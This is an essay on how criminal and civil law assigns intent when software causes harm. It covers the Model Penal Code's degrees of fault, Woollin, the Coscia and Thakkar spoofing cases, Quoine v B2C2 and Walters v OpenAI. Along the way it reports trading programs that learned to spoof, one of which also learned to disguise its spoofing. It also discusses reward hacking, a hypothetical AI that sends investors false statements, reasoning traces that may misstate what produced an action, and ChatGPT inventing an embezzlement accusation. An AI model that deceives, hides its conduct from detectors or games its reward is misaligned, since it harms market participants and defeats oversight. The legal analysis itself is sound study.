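# When an automated system's harmful action counts as intended in law

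## Degrees of fault and the ways software chooses

The legal consequences of a harmful act often depend on the state of mind of whoever did it. The same death can be murder, manslaughter or an accident that leads to no charge. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Judges and legislators developed the categories of mens rea over centuries with human defendants in mind. Software now makes many choices that people used to make when it steers cars, places trades, answers customers and operates other computers. When one of those choices hurts somebody, a court has to apply the old categories even though no person may have decided anything at the moment of harm.

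Suppose a woman is driving behind a van on a city street when a crate falls off it. She swerves right, mounts the kerb and breaks a pedestrian's leg. Whether she injured the pedestrian intentionally depends on facts that nobody can see in the swerve itself: what she was trying to do, what she expected, and whether she had noticed anyone standing there.

### The ladder of fault

American criminal law mostly classifies degrees of fault using four terms from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute adopted in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many states have copied at least part of the code. Section 2.02 ranks the four terms by blame.

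Purpose, also called direct intention, is the highest degree of fault. The driver acts purposely if injuring the pedestrian is her "conscious object". Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021) gave the clear example of a driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. Hatred isn't necessary. If the woman's brakes had failed and she aimed at the pedestrian to slow the car, she would have acted purposely, however sorry she felt, because the collision was her means of stopping. Under the Code, a purpose that depends on a condition still counts, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

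The next degree of fault is knowledge, where the driver does not want to hit anyone but is aware that a collision is "practically certain". She sees that the pedestrian is pinned between the kerb and a wall and that there is no room, but swerves anyway to spare her car. Kagan's example was a getaway driver who would prefer a clear road but runs down the pedestrian in front of him.

A reckless driver "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The woman is reckless if she sees people on the pavement, thinks she will probably miss them, and swerves to save her paintwork. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, gave the example of a man who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and paralyses a child. Kavanaugh called the difference between knowledge and recklessness "one of degree, not of kind", since a knowing driver and a reckless one are both aware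 of a danger and only its size varies. He is right about awareness, but recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable and that disregarding it be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Knowledge has no such requirement. If the woman had swerved to avoid a toddler instead of a crate, at the same odds of hitting someone, she might have committed no crime.

Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. The driver is negligent if she never looked at the pavement but should have. For a criminal conviction, the Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care, whereas an ordinary lapse is enough in a civil suit. Both use the standard of a "reasonable person" rather than an average one. Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the average driver occasionally texts at the wheel, which a reasonable driver does not do.

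Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no fault. If a traffic law simply forbids driving on the pavement, the woman has broken it even if she did everything a careful driver could. The Code calls this "absolute liability" and reserves it for petty offences and for crimes in other statutes where the legislature plainly wanted it. Civil law uses it more freely, notably against manufacturers of defective products.

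Proof of a higher degree of fault always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who must show recklessness can meet that requirement by proving purpose. Where a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, and negligence is enough only if the statute includes it.

A difference of one degree of fault can add years to a prison sentence. Charles Borden had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried at most ten years. Three earlier convictions for "violent felonies" would have raised the sentence to at least fifteen. One of Borden's three was for reckless assault, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that reckless assault did not count. Purpose is the most culpable state of mind and "the hardest to prove", as Kagan wrote for the Court in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023).

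### Foreseeing a harm and intending it

Legal systems disagree about whether the driver who swerves knowing she will hit the pedestrian has "intended" the injury. Under the *Model Penal Code* she has not, because "intentionally" there means "purposely", and she acted knowingly. Lawyers elsewhere say that she has an oblique intention, meaning that she knew the result was practically certain but did not aim at it.

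The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill the boy or seriously hurt him. Murder in English law requires an intention to do one or the other, so the case depended on what the father had foreseen. The trial judge first told the jury they had to be sure that serious harm was virtually certain and that the father had realised this. After an overnight break, the judge told them it was enough if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious harm. The jury convicted him of murder. The Lords held that the looser wording blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

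Under the rule that came out of the case, death or serious injury must have been "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)", and the defendant must have known it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, conceded that a terrorist whose bomb kills a disposal officer may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and would then be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. He thought that acceptable because manslaughter can also bring a life sentence. Lawyers still argue over how far the rule goes. Steyn's summary was that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. But the model direction only sets out when jurors may find intention, and the Court of Appeal in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) treated it as a rule about evidence, which leaves the jury free not to find intention.

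American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, goes further and includes foresight in the definition of intent. Under section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". The textbook illustration is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*. A five-year-old, Brian Dailey, moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell. Brian had the intent required for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not mean to hurt her or play a trick on her.

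Whether our driver intended the harm therefore depends on which legal rule applies. With the same state of mind, the driver acted knowingly under the *Model Penal Code* and committed an intentional tort in most of the United States, and an English jury may find that the driver intended serious harm.

Even so, foreseeing harm is different from intending it, and courts sometimes insist on the difference. According to the book chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, an intended effect is a reason for the action, while a foreseen side effect is one the person expects, and might even welcome, but does not act to achieve. The US Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), an assisted suicide case quoted in LSU Law's *Right to Pain Relief*. The Court said the law distinguishes acts done "because of" an end from acts done "in spite of" their foreseen consequences.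 It borrowed an appeal judge's example of General Eisenhower, who knew that many of the soldiers sent to the Normandy beaches would die, but whose purpose was to liberate Europe. A useful check is whether the person would have considered the action a failure had the harm not happened. By that test, the driver who hates her neighbour would have failed if he jumped clear, while the driver dodging the crate would be relieved.

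### Four ways a program picks an action

If software had been driving instead of the woman and had made the same swerve, what investigators could find out afterwards would depend heavily on how the software selects its actions.

The oldest method is fixed rules. For example, a programmer writes that if an object lies within stopping distance and the space to the right is clear, the car steers right. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, notes that people write such rules and the system does not learn them, so the same input produces the same output. Fixed rules leave good evidence. The code survives, usually with a history of who changed which line and when, and if the car stored its sensor readings, an engineer can replay the accident and see the rule being triggered. To find out why the programmer wrote the rule,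 investigators need design documents, emails or testimony.

A planner works differently. It generates many candidate manoeuvres, predicts what each would lead to, gives each a score with a formula called a cost function, and carries out the cheapest. In a stripped-down version, the cost of a manoeuvre is the probability of each bad outcome times a weight for how bad it is, added up:

cost = (chance of hitting the crate × 100) + (chance of hitting a person × 10,000)

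Suppose braking in the lane has a 90% chance of hitting the crate and poses no danger to pedestrians, which gives it an expected penalty of 90. Swerving avoids the crate, but the planner estimates a 0.5% chance of hitting the pedestrian, which gives it an expected penalty of 50, so the car swerves. If the estimate had been 2%, the penalty for swerving would have been 200 and the car would have braked.

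Nobody wrote a rule for this street or this crate, but the planner's numbers correspond rather closely to the degrees of fault. Currently, the planner accepts a small risk to a person to avoid a likely dent, which resembles recklessness if the trade is a bad one. If the weight on a person were cut from 10,000 to 50, the car would swerve even at a 99% chance of a collision (a penalty of 49.5 against 90), which resembles oblique intention. If the weight were negative, so that hitting someone improved the score, the collision would be a goal. If the cameras plainly showed the pedestrian but the software put the chance of a collision at zero, the nearest human counterpart would be a driver who failed to look. Computer scientists have developed formal definitions of intention from comparisons of this kind.

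Software that chooses by scoring its options can leave an excellent record of the weights, the predictions, and the rejected options with their scores. But this record exists only if the developer chose to log it. If a car stores only its final steering command, investigators have to reconstruct the comparison, which requires the exact software version and inputs.

Then there are policies learned from rewards. A policy is a function that takes in a situation and puts out an action. In training, the system acts in a simulator or in the world, receives a numerical reward after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numbers, its weights, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. (These weights are a different thing from the handful of weights in a cost function: there may be millions or billions of them, and no engineer sets them by hand.) The training objective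 is usually the expected total reward,

J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step and E stands for the average over many runs. A developer might give a point for each metre of progress and take away a thousand for a collision.

After training, the policy need not calculate J or compare options when the crate falls. It takes in images and outputs a steering angle. The surviving record therefore consists of the training objective, the training data and logs, the test results, the weights, and whatever the car stored of its inputs and outputs. None of these states a value for harm to a pedestrian. The objective shows what the developer rewarded but is weaker evidence of what the policy learned. The car may have swerved because its training scenes seldom had people on the kerb, or because it found a way of collecting points that nobody anticipated.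 The Law Commission describes the latter, known as reward hacking, as optimising an outcome in a manner the developers did not intend. Unanticipated behaviour can also be benign. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat professional players by combining learned policies with a search through future moves, once played a move that expert observers thought unwise but that helped it win. Researchers can examine the model internals, which are the weights and the activity they produce, but Rane is right that it is difficult even to define "intent" in those terms.

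The newest kind is the language model agent. A language model produces text piece by piece, and developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a vehicle's controls. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, and the model writes out some steps, issues a command to a tool, receives the result as text, and continues until the task is done. The Law Commission's example is an agent that books a holiday by breaking the job into finding a destination, comparing hotels and paying for flights within a budget. These agents leave a longer written record than the other kinds: the instructions, the written reasoning (also called the chain of thought), every command and every result. If the car's log contained the sentence "the pavement is occupied but swerving protects the vehicle", a jury would find it hard to ignore. But the written reasoning is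 itself an output of the model, and it may leave out or misstate what produced the action. Most systems also pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same instructions can yield a different answer on a second run. This means that a replay that ends in braking does not prove that the original swerve was a fluke.

Real products mix these methods. A car may use a learned network to recognise pedestrians, a planner to choose a path and a few fixed rules to override both. A single collision can therefore leave good evidence of how one part of the choice was made and almost none for another part.

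### The system's behaviour and the defendant's mind

Every case of this sort raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the system's behaviour has the structure of an intention, with the harm as a goal or a means to one. The second, about the defendant, is whose state of mind the law counts and what that state of mind was.

Software cannot be the defendant. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. In the Law Commission's view, AI systems in England and Wales have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and a knowledge requirement depends on what the relevant person knew. Any "knowledge" the AI itself may have does not satisfy that requirement.

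Two of the Commission's examples show how much the answers can differ. In the first, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more people to sign, and it sends them. No employee reads the messages. The system's behaviour looks much like fraud, with the falsehoods as the means and the signatures as the goal. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any particular statement, so there is no crime unless the prosecution can show that it was reckless, meaning that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably.

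In the other example, by contrast, a well-tested household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can establish why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have worked out that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess, in which case the injury was a means to an end. These explanations are very different in structure, but the difference may not matter for a negligence claim, since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism. The claim then depends on whether the people who built and sold the robot took reasonable care.

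Identifying the right person can be difficult because one company may train a model, another adapt it, a third build it into a product and a fourth use it, each with a different view of what might go wrong. If the defendant is a company, the court must also apply the rules of attribution, which determine when one person's acts or knowledge count as the company's.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), think the law is better prepared for this than it looks. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a report on someone's inner life, since courts routinely infer it from conduct or impute it to entities without minds. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" conclude with no human review, and Gervais and Nay locate the necessary intent in the decision to deploy the system. They would extend that approach by attributing AI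 conduct to human principals, while other scholars would redefine intent for machines or do without it. Gervais and Nay's argument is convincing for contracts, which have long depended on outward appearances, but weaker for serious crimes. Courts do infer a defendant's purpose from circumstances, but that purpose is still a fact about the defendant. The father in *Woollin* escaped a murder conviction because the jury had not been properly asked what he foresaw.

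The car chooses within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to deliberate, so a court can judge only what people did earlier, when they wrote the rule, set the weights, approved the release or left the system running after a warning. The more closely a person specified the software's behaviour, the more that behaviour reveals about the person's state of mind. If a programmer wrote code that explicitly rewarded collisions, the code is strong evidence of intent. A company whose software learned to seek collisions because of a badly chosen reward may not have known, and evidence that it did would have to come from its test results, its incident reports and the messages of the staff who read them.

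## Proving purpose from a program's design in the Coscia spoofing case

In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodity futures trader, had a programmer build software that placed large orders and withdrew them a fraction of a second later. A Chicago jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015. Nobody had considered each order individually, so prosecutors had to prove his intent from what he had asked the programmer for and what the software then did.

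Spoofing means placing an order that one intends to cancel, usually to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Congress outlawed it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. The offence depends almost entirely on intent. A trader who cancels an order he had hoped would fill has broken no law, but the same order and cancellation are a crime if he planned to cancel when he placed the order. Prosecutors need not show that the orders manipulated the market, according to Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction.

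### One cycle of the program

Spoofing works because traders watch the order book, the exchange's list of orders waiting to trade. Many buy orders suggest that the price is about to rise, so other traders hurry to buy. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this effect on Nasdaq in April 2023. When the buy orders at the best price added up to more than twice the sell orders, traders sent orders to buy Apple shares immediately about once every two seconds. When the sell orders were more than twice the buy orders, they did so about once every 17 seconds.

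Coscia's trading in copper shows how he used this. In one round, his software placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. (The exchange quoted copper in steps of five.) It then placed large orders to buy, first at 32740, then at 32745 and 32750. These orders made copper appear to be in heavy demand, and somebody bought his five contracts at 32755.

The software then did the same in reverse. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 contracts for sale, at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell almost at once, the small order filled at 32750, and the software cancelled the large ones. Coscia gained one price step on each of five contracts. The whole process took about two-thirds of a second, and the software repeated it tens of thousands of times over roughly ten weeks. It placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him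 $1.4 million.

### How the court found intent

The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the software. Park testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that it should get other firms' algorithms to react.

Park also explained that the software cancelled a large order if another trader began to fill it, once the small order on the other side had filled completely, or after a set time, usually a matter of milliseconds. The small orders had no comparable safeguards against being filled. When investigators at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of these markets, asked Coscia why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the small orders obviously carried less risk.

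That is the best innocent explanation, since his large orders at times put up to $50 million at risk. But it doesn't explain why he placed such risky orders at all. Coscia had told the CFTC that he had noticed from watching the screen that there was more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. This comes close to conceding the prosecution's theory, because by his own account he placed the large orders to get the small ones filled.

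The trading records fitted Park's description:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Share on the market for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

An expert witness also testified that the average order Coscia displayed was about 16 times as large as his average trade (1,592%), compared with 91% to 264% for other traders. Judge Ripple conceded that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but held that the evidence as a whole allowed a rational jury to find that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

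Coscia's lawyers replied that fast cancellation is ordinary in electronic markets, that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his intentions from those of other traders. They argued from this that the statute was too vague to enforce fairly. The court answered that the statute so plainly covered Coscia's conduct that he could not complain about how it might apply to other people. It added that the need to prove intent limits whom prosecutors can charge. Unlike a spoofer, who never means the order to fill, a legitimate trader cancels because of something that happens after placing it.

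Legitimate orders can also be cancelled on preset conditions, but the conditions in Coscia's software left no outcome in which he wanted the large order to trade. If other traders ignored it, a timer cancelled it. If they started to fill it, the software withdrew the rest. Once the small order filled, the large one had served its purpose. A "fill-or-kill" order, which traders use legitimately, also disappears within moments, but only if the exchange cannot fill it at once, and the trader wants it to fill. A trader can therefore cancel 98 orders out of 100 and still want all of them to fill.

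The defence also argued that the orders were real because anyone could trade against them, and thousands of trades did go through. A similar argument had worked in *United States v. Radley* (2009), a propane case, where the judge found that bids were not misleading because the bidders were willing and able to honour them. Ripple thought the comparison failed because Coscia had commissioned a program that took steps to avoid trading on the large orders, and the few that filled did so contrary to his plan.

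The software's speed did not weaken the case against Coscia. He could not have thought about each of 450,000 orders, yet Ripple wrote throughout of what Coscia intended when he placed them. Coscia had decided in advance what would happen to every large order, and the software carried out that decision. A specification that a person writes or dictates can therefore prove that person's purpose, however fast the program runs. Whether it proves anything about the programmer is a separate question.

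### The failed case against a programmer

Park was a witness and never a defendant. Jitesh Thakkar was the first non-trader the Justice Department prosecuted over spoofing, according to *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), a trial report by the law firm Perkins Coie. Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, which wrote software for traders. One client was Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and whose trading allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes.

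Sarao had asked Edge for a "back-of-the-book" function, which kept his large orders last in line to be filled while he traded a smaller order on the other side. The Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* page lists one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. For the spoofing counts, prosecutors argued that Thakkar had knowingly helped Sarao.

The specification looked nearly as suspicious as Coscia's. Sarao testified that Thakkar had drafted a contract reflecting that Sarao did not want certain orders to fill. The two had also discussed a function to cancel those orders as soon as they began to fill. Sarao was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to understand the program's purpose.

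But Sarao was a poor witness for the government on what Thakkar himself intended. He admitted that he and Thakkar had never agreed to spoof the market, that he did not think they were colluding in a crime, and that he alone decided when to place or cancel an order and whether to use the special function. Thakkar's defence was that he had passed a client's requirements to his employees and had never met Sarao in person.

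The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy in the middle of the trial. The jury could not agree on the other two counts, reportedly splitting ten to two for acquittal, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). The government dropped the case later that month, according to the firm's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

The government lacked evidence of Thakkar's own state of mind. The specification showed what Sarao wanted, and Sarao had already pleaded guilty. To convict Thakkar, jurors needed proof that he understood the purpose of the request, such as a message from Sarao about fooling other traders. Coscia had said something similar to Park, but prosecutors did not charge Park, later explaining that he had not known Coscia intended to do wrong. The payments did not strengthen the government's case against Thakkar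 either. Edge received a $24,200 fee and no share of the more than $1 million that Sarao made on spoofed trades with the software.

In the CFTC's civil case, however, a court order found that Thakkar's company, Edge, had aided and abetted the spoofing (CFTC, *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement*, 2020). Edge had agreed to the order as part of a settlement, so no jury weighed the evidence. Rosen (2020) reported that Edge would pay $72,600, three times its fee, and that the CFTC would permanently drop its charges against Thakkar.

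### Programs that learn to manipulate

Unlike Coscia's program, a learning program can arrive at a decoy without anyone asking for one. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a simulated stock market with about a thousand artificial traders, ten of which could be fooled because they predicted prices from the order book. Byrd then added a program that learned by trial and error. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could buy immediately, place a waiting order to buy slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel that order, sell, or do nothing.

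After ten simulated days of training, the program was placing and then cancelling buy orders, and taking its profits mainly from the traders that watched the order book. Byrd measured the spoofing with a separate detector that scored sequences of orders from 0 to 1. The learning program averaged 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a program that Byrd had written to spoof and zero for one that traded without spoofing. A restricted version of the learning program, which could neither leave an order waiting nor cancel one, did not spoof and made about $400 a day. The unrestricted version made about $62,000 a day with its largest waiting orders, and nearly twice that at a smaller size.

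Byrd's setup helped the program discover spoofing. Byrd had chosen the available actions and the size of the waiting orders, and had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable in this market. The detector was also trained on examples from a spoofer that Byrd had written by hand, so a high score means only that the program's behaviour resembled that spoofer's. But each available action was lawful, the reward had no term for deception, and the program itself learned the order in which to combine the actions.

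Cartea and colleagues reached a similar result mathematically. They modelled a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, and penalised it for holding too much inventory. They gave it no spoofing action and worked out which strategy any competent learning algorithm would settle on. With conditions estimated from Nasdaq data, the best strategy for every stock they examined included spoofing at some range of tolerance for holding inventory. The algorithm is doing exactly what its objective rewards, which they stress is not a malfunction, so an engineer looking for a bug would not find one.

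Their definition of spoofing is broader than the American crime, though. They count as spoofing any large order followed at the next step by an order on the opposite side. In some of these sequences, the market maker does better if the large order fills, because it can then resell quickly at a profit. An order placed in the hope that it will fill is not spoofing under the statute, so some of the behaviour in their model would be legal under that provision even if a person had planned it.

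Programs can also learn manipulative tactics that don't involve cancelled orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program in a simulated market where its own trades moved the price. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last, a form of "pump and dump". It made a small but statistically significant profit at moderate volatility, but did not when prices swung more widely. The evidence that the program discovered the tactic itself is weakened by two design choices: a rule required it to finish with no stock, and the reward formula favoured buying at each step. When the researchers reversed a sign in the formula, the program sold first instead.

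Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found few studies of such agents trading together in a live market. No experiment described here shows a learning program spoofing on a real exchange.

If a trading program learned to spoof without being told to, a prosecutor could still collect the kind of statistics that helped convict Coscia, such as the tiny share of large orders filled, the short time they stayed open, and the difference between large and small orders. But the rest of the case would be missing, because no programmer could testify to being asked for a decoy and nobody would have written the conditions for cancelling. The training objective would be to make money, which is what every trading firm wants. A test of the program's own goals might show that it used the large orders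 to move the price, but the statute requires that a person intended to cancel them.

In guidance that Byrd quotes, the CFTC stated that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation", so recklessness would not substitute for intent. Byrd cautiously infers that inadvertent spoofing by a learning program may not currently break the law. Offences that require an agreement have a similar problem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews work in which trading programs that learn sustained collusive profits without agreeing or communicating.

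Cartea and colleagues report that the Dutch financial markets authority and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, have expressed concern about algorithms learning to manipulate markets. European Union rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms for unintended behaviour. This duty applies regardless of anyone's intent.

If a firm learns from its logs that its program is placing and withdrawing large orders, understands why this is profitable and leaves the program running, it can no longer claim that the spoofing is inadvertent. *Coscia* does not settle whether that knowledge is enough to meet the intent requirement. Ripple described the requirement as a specific intent to cancel, and the firm could say that it merely expected the cancellations. But a jury might well infer from the firm's decision to keep the profitable program running that it wanted the orders to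 act as decoys.

Byrd's remedy was to build the detector into training, so that the program earned less, or became less likely to choose an action, when its behaviour looked like spoofing. The average score fell below 0.08, and the program still made about $20,000 a day. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require such measures, but concedes that they suppress only what the detector recognises. This limit is serious because *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a model learned both to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as legitimate market making. The safeguard would also complicate a later trial, because it would be evidence both that the firm had tried to prevent spoofing and that it knew its program might learn to do it.

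## Whose knowledge counts in the Quoine and Walters cases

Coscia decided in advance what his software would do and knew why he wanted it. Maxime Boonen, who designed trading software for the English firm B2C2, gave his program a price that he hardly expected anyone to pay. Around midnight on 19 April 2017, the program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its market value, and Boonen found out the next morning. Whether B2C2 could keep the money depended largely on what he had known and when. The Singapore Court of Appeal divided four to one on the question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

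### How the trades happened

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market making on it. Its market-making software set prices using those on other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the software to match, so the software lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether against bitcoin. No warning appeared, because error messages were turned off.

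Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled. Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange continually estimated what it would cost them to buy it back at the prices on offer. With few sellers left, the estimated cost rose so high that the exchange's software treated both customers as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

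B2C2's price was soon the best available. Boonen's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange, but when there were too few, it used a figure he had entered beforehand, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the exchange took about 3,092 bitcoin from the two customers' accounts in return for 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar had owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

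Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's user agreement that made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract if they made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side only ought to have known (constructive knowledge), a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Two programs had made these contracts, and no person on either side knew about them at the time.

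### The majority and the programmer's mind

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, considered the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. Menon considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. He included the time after the program was written because a programmer might later discover that other traders were making a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

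Critics of the trial judgment objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. Menon answered that Boonen did not need to foresee the forgotten software changes, only the type of mistake. The majority described the required knowledge in two ways. In one passage, the programmer must have known, or had reason to know, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake". In the next, it is enough that he thought a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. The second is much easier to satisfy. The majority applied the first to Boonen, but he would have won under either because the trial judge had found that he did not set out to exploit anyone.

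The evidence about the fallback price mostly supported that finding. The program calculated its prices in a chain of steps, and if the first step had no price, the whole chain failed. Boonen wanted the program to run continuously with little supervision, so he made sure that it always had a price. He first chose "a very high number", then 50, then 10, partly because a higher price might trigger a halt on the exchange. That reason is evidence both for and against the finding, since it suggests that he wanted the orders to remain live, but also that he did not rule out a trade at 10 happening without a mistake. He had also edited the program on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error, but the trial judge accepted that this was a coincidence.

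At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that this showed Boonen knew there had been a mistake. Menon replied that it showed only what Boonen knew after the contracts had been made, and that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way. The trial judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. That seems fair because, unlike Coscia's large orders, whose only purpose was to mislead, the fallback price would have served its purpose even if nobody had ever traded at it.

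The majority also rejected the defence for a reason that did not depend on Boonen. In its view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, but they had made no mistake about the terms of the trades, because both programs had worked as designed. A mistaken assumption about the background to a contract does not make the contract void.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that this was not a mistake about a term, but he would still have let Quoine undo the trades. He proposed that courts ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened that night. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that the price of ether had not changed dramatically, and its own email showed what a reasonable trader would have thought. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and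 people who use them have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

Mance objected mainly that almost nobody could satisfy the majority's test. Quoine would have to prove either that Boonen had foreseen what happened that night or that he believed every possible trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. If the two sides had met in person, a judge would have considered the state of the market when they agreed the price. Mance did not think their use of computers was a reason to ignore it.

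The majority thought his approach artificial. The traders had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed trades before they went through, and Menon would not give them "another last look" afterwards. Quoine had also tried to reserve the power to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it put this in a risk statement on its website without giving users enough notice to make it part of the contract.

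When a program meets a situation that nobody considered, the majority's rule gives a predictable answer but not a very good one. The trade stands because nobody knew of the mistake. This gives programmers some reason not to think too hard about rare failures. The court limited that incentive by treating wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A programmer may also lose because of what he ought to have known, but only if the other side also proves unconscionable conduct. Mance's test works better here because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the failure. It would give the same answer in one of his own examples, where a mouse chews through the exchange's cable.

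His test is harder to apply when the error is less obvious. Any trader would recognise a price 250 times the market rate as an error, but a price twice the market rate during a crash might be an error or a panic. Mance left open what should happen if a trader merely ought to have realised that something was wrong. Automated trades can also involve third parties before anyone notices the error. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges when Quoine reversed the trades. Mance accepted that courts must protect innocent third parties, but B2C2 had not raised the point.

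Mance's test is therefore a good way to decide whether somebody should return a windfall, but it's less suited to deciding whether somebody is to blame. He compared it with the legal test for dishonesty, in which a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew and then judges the conduct by ordinary standards. But Mance would treat the trader as having knowledge that no one had at the time.

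Both opinions concerned a deterministic program, and the trial judge had warned that the law might need to develop for an AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore doctrine, discusses whose mental state would count if such a system made the contract with no person involved at the time. Determinism is not quite the right dividing line, because a trained neural network can also give the same output for the same input if its weights are fixed and the developer removes the random element. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had personally chosen the number 10. Nobody chooses the individual responses of a learned system, so its developers may have no reasons for a court to examine.

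### ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters

That difficulty arose in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after two more attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The complaint contained no such accusation. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

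Walters sued for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had suffered no damage he could recover for. Third, he could not show that OpenAI was at fault, through either negligence or "actual malice".

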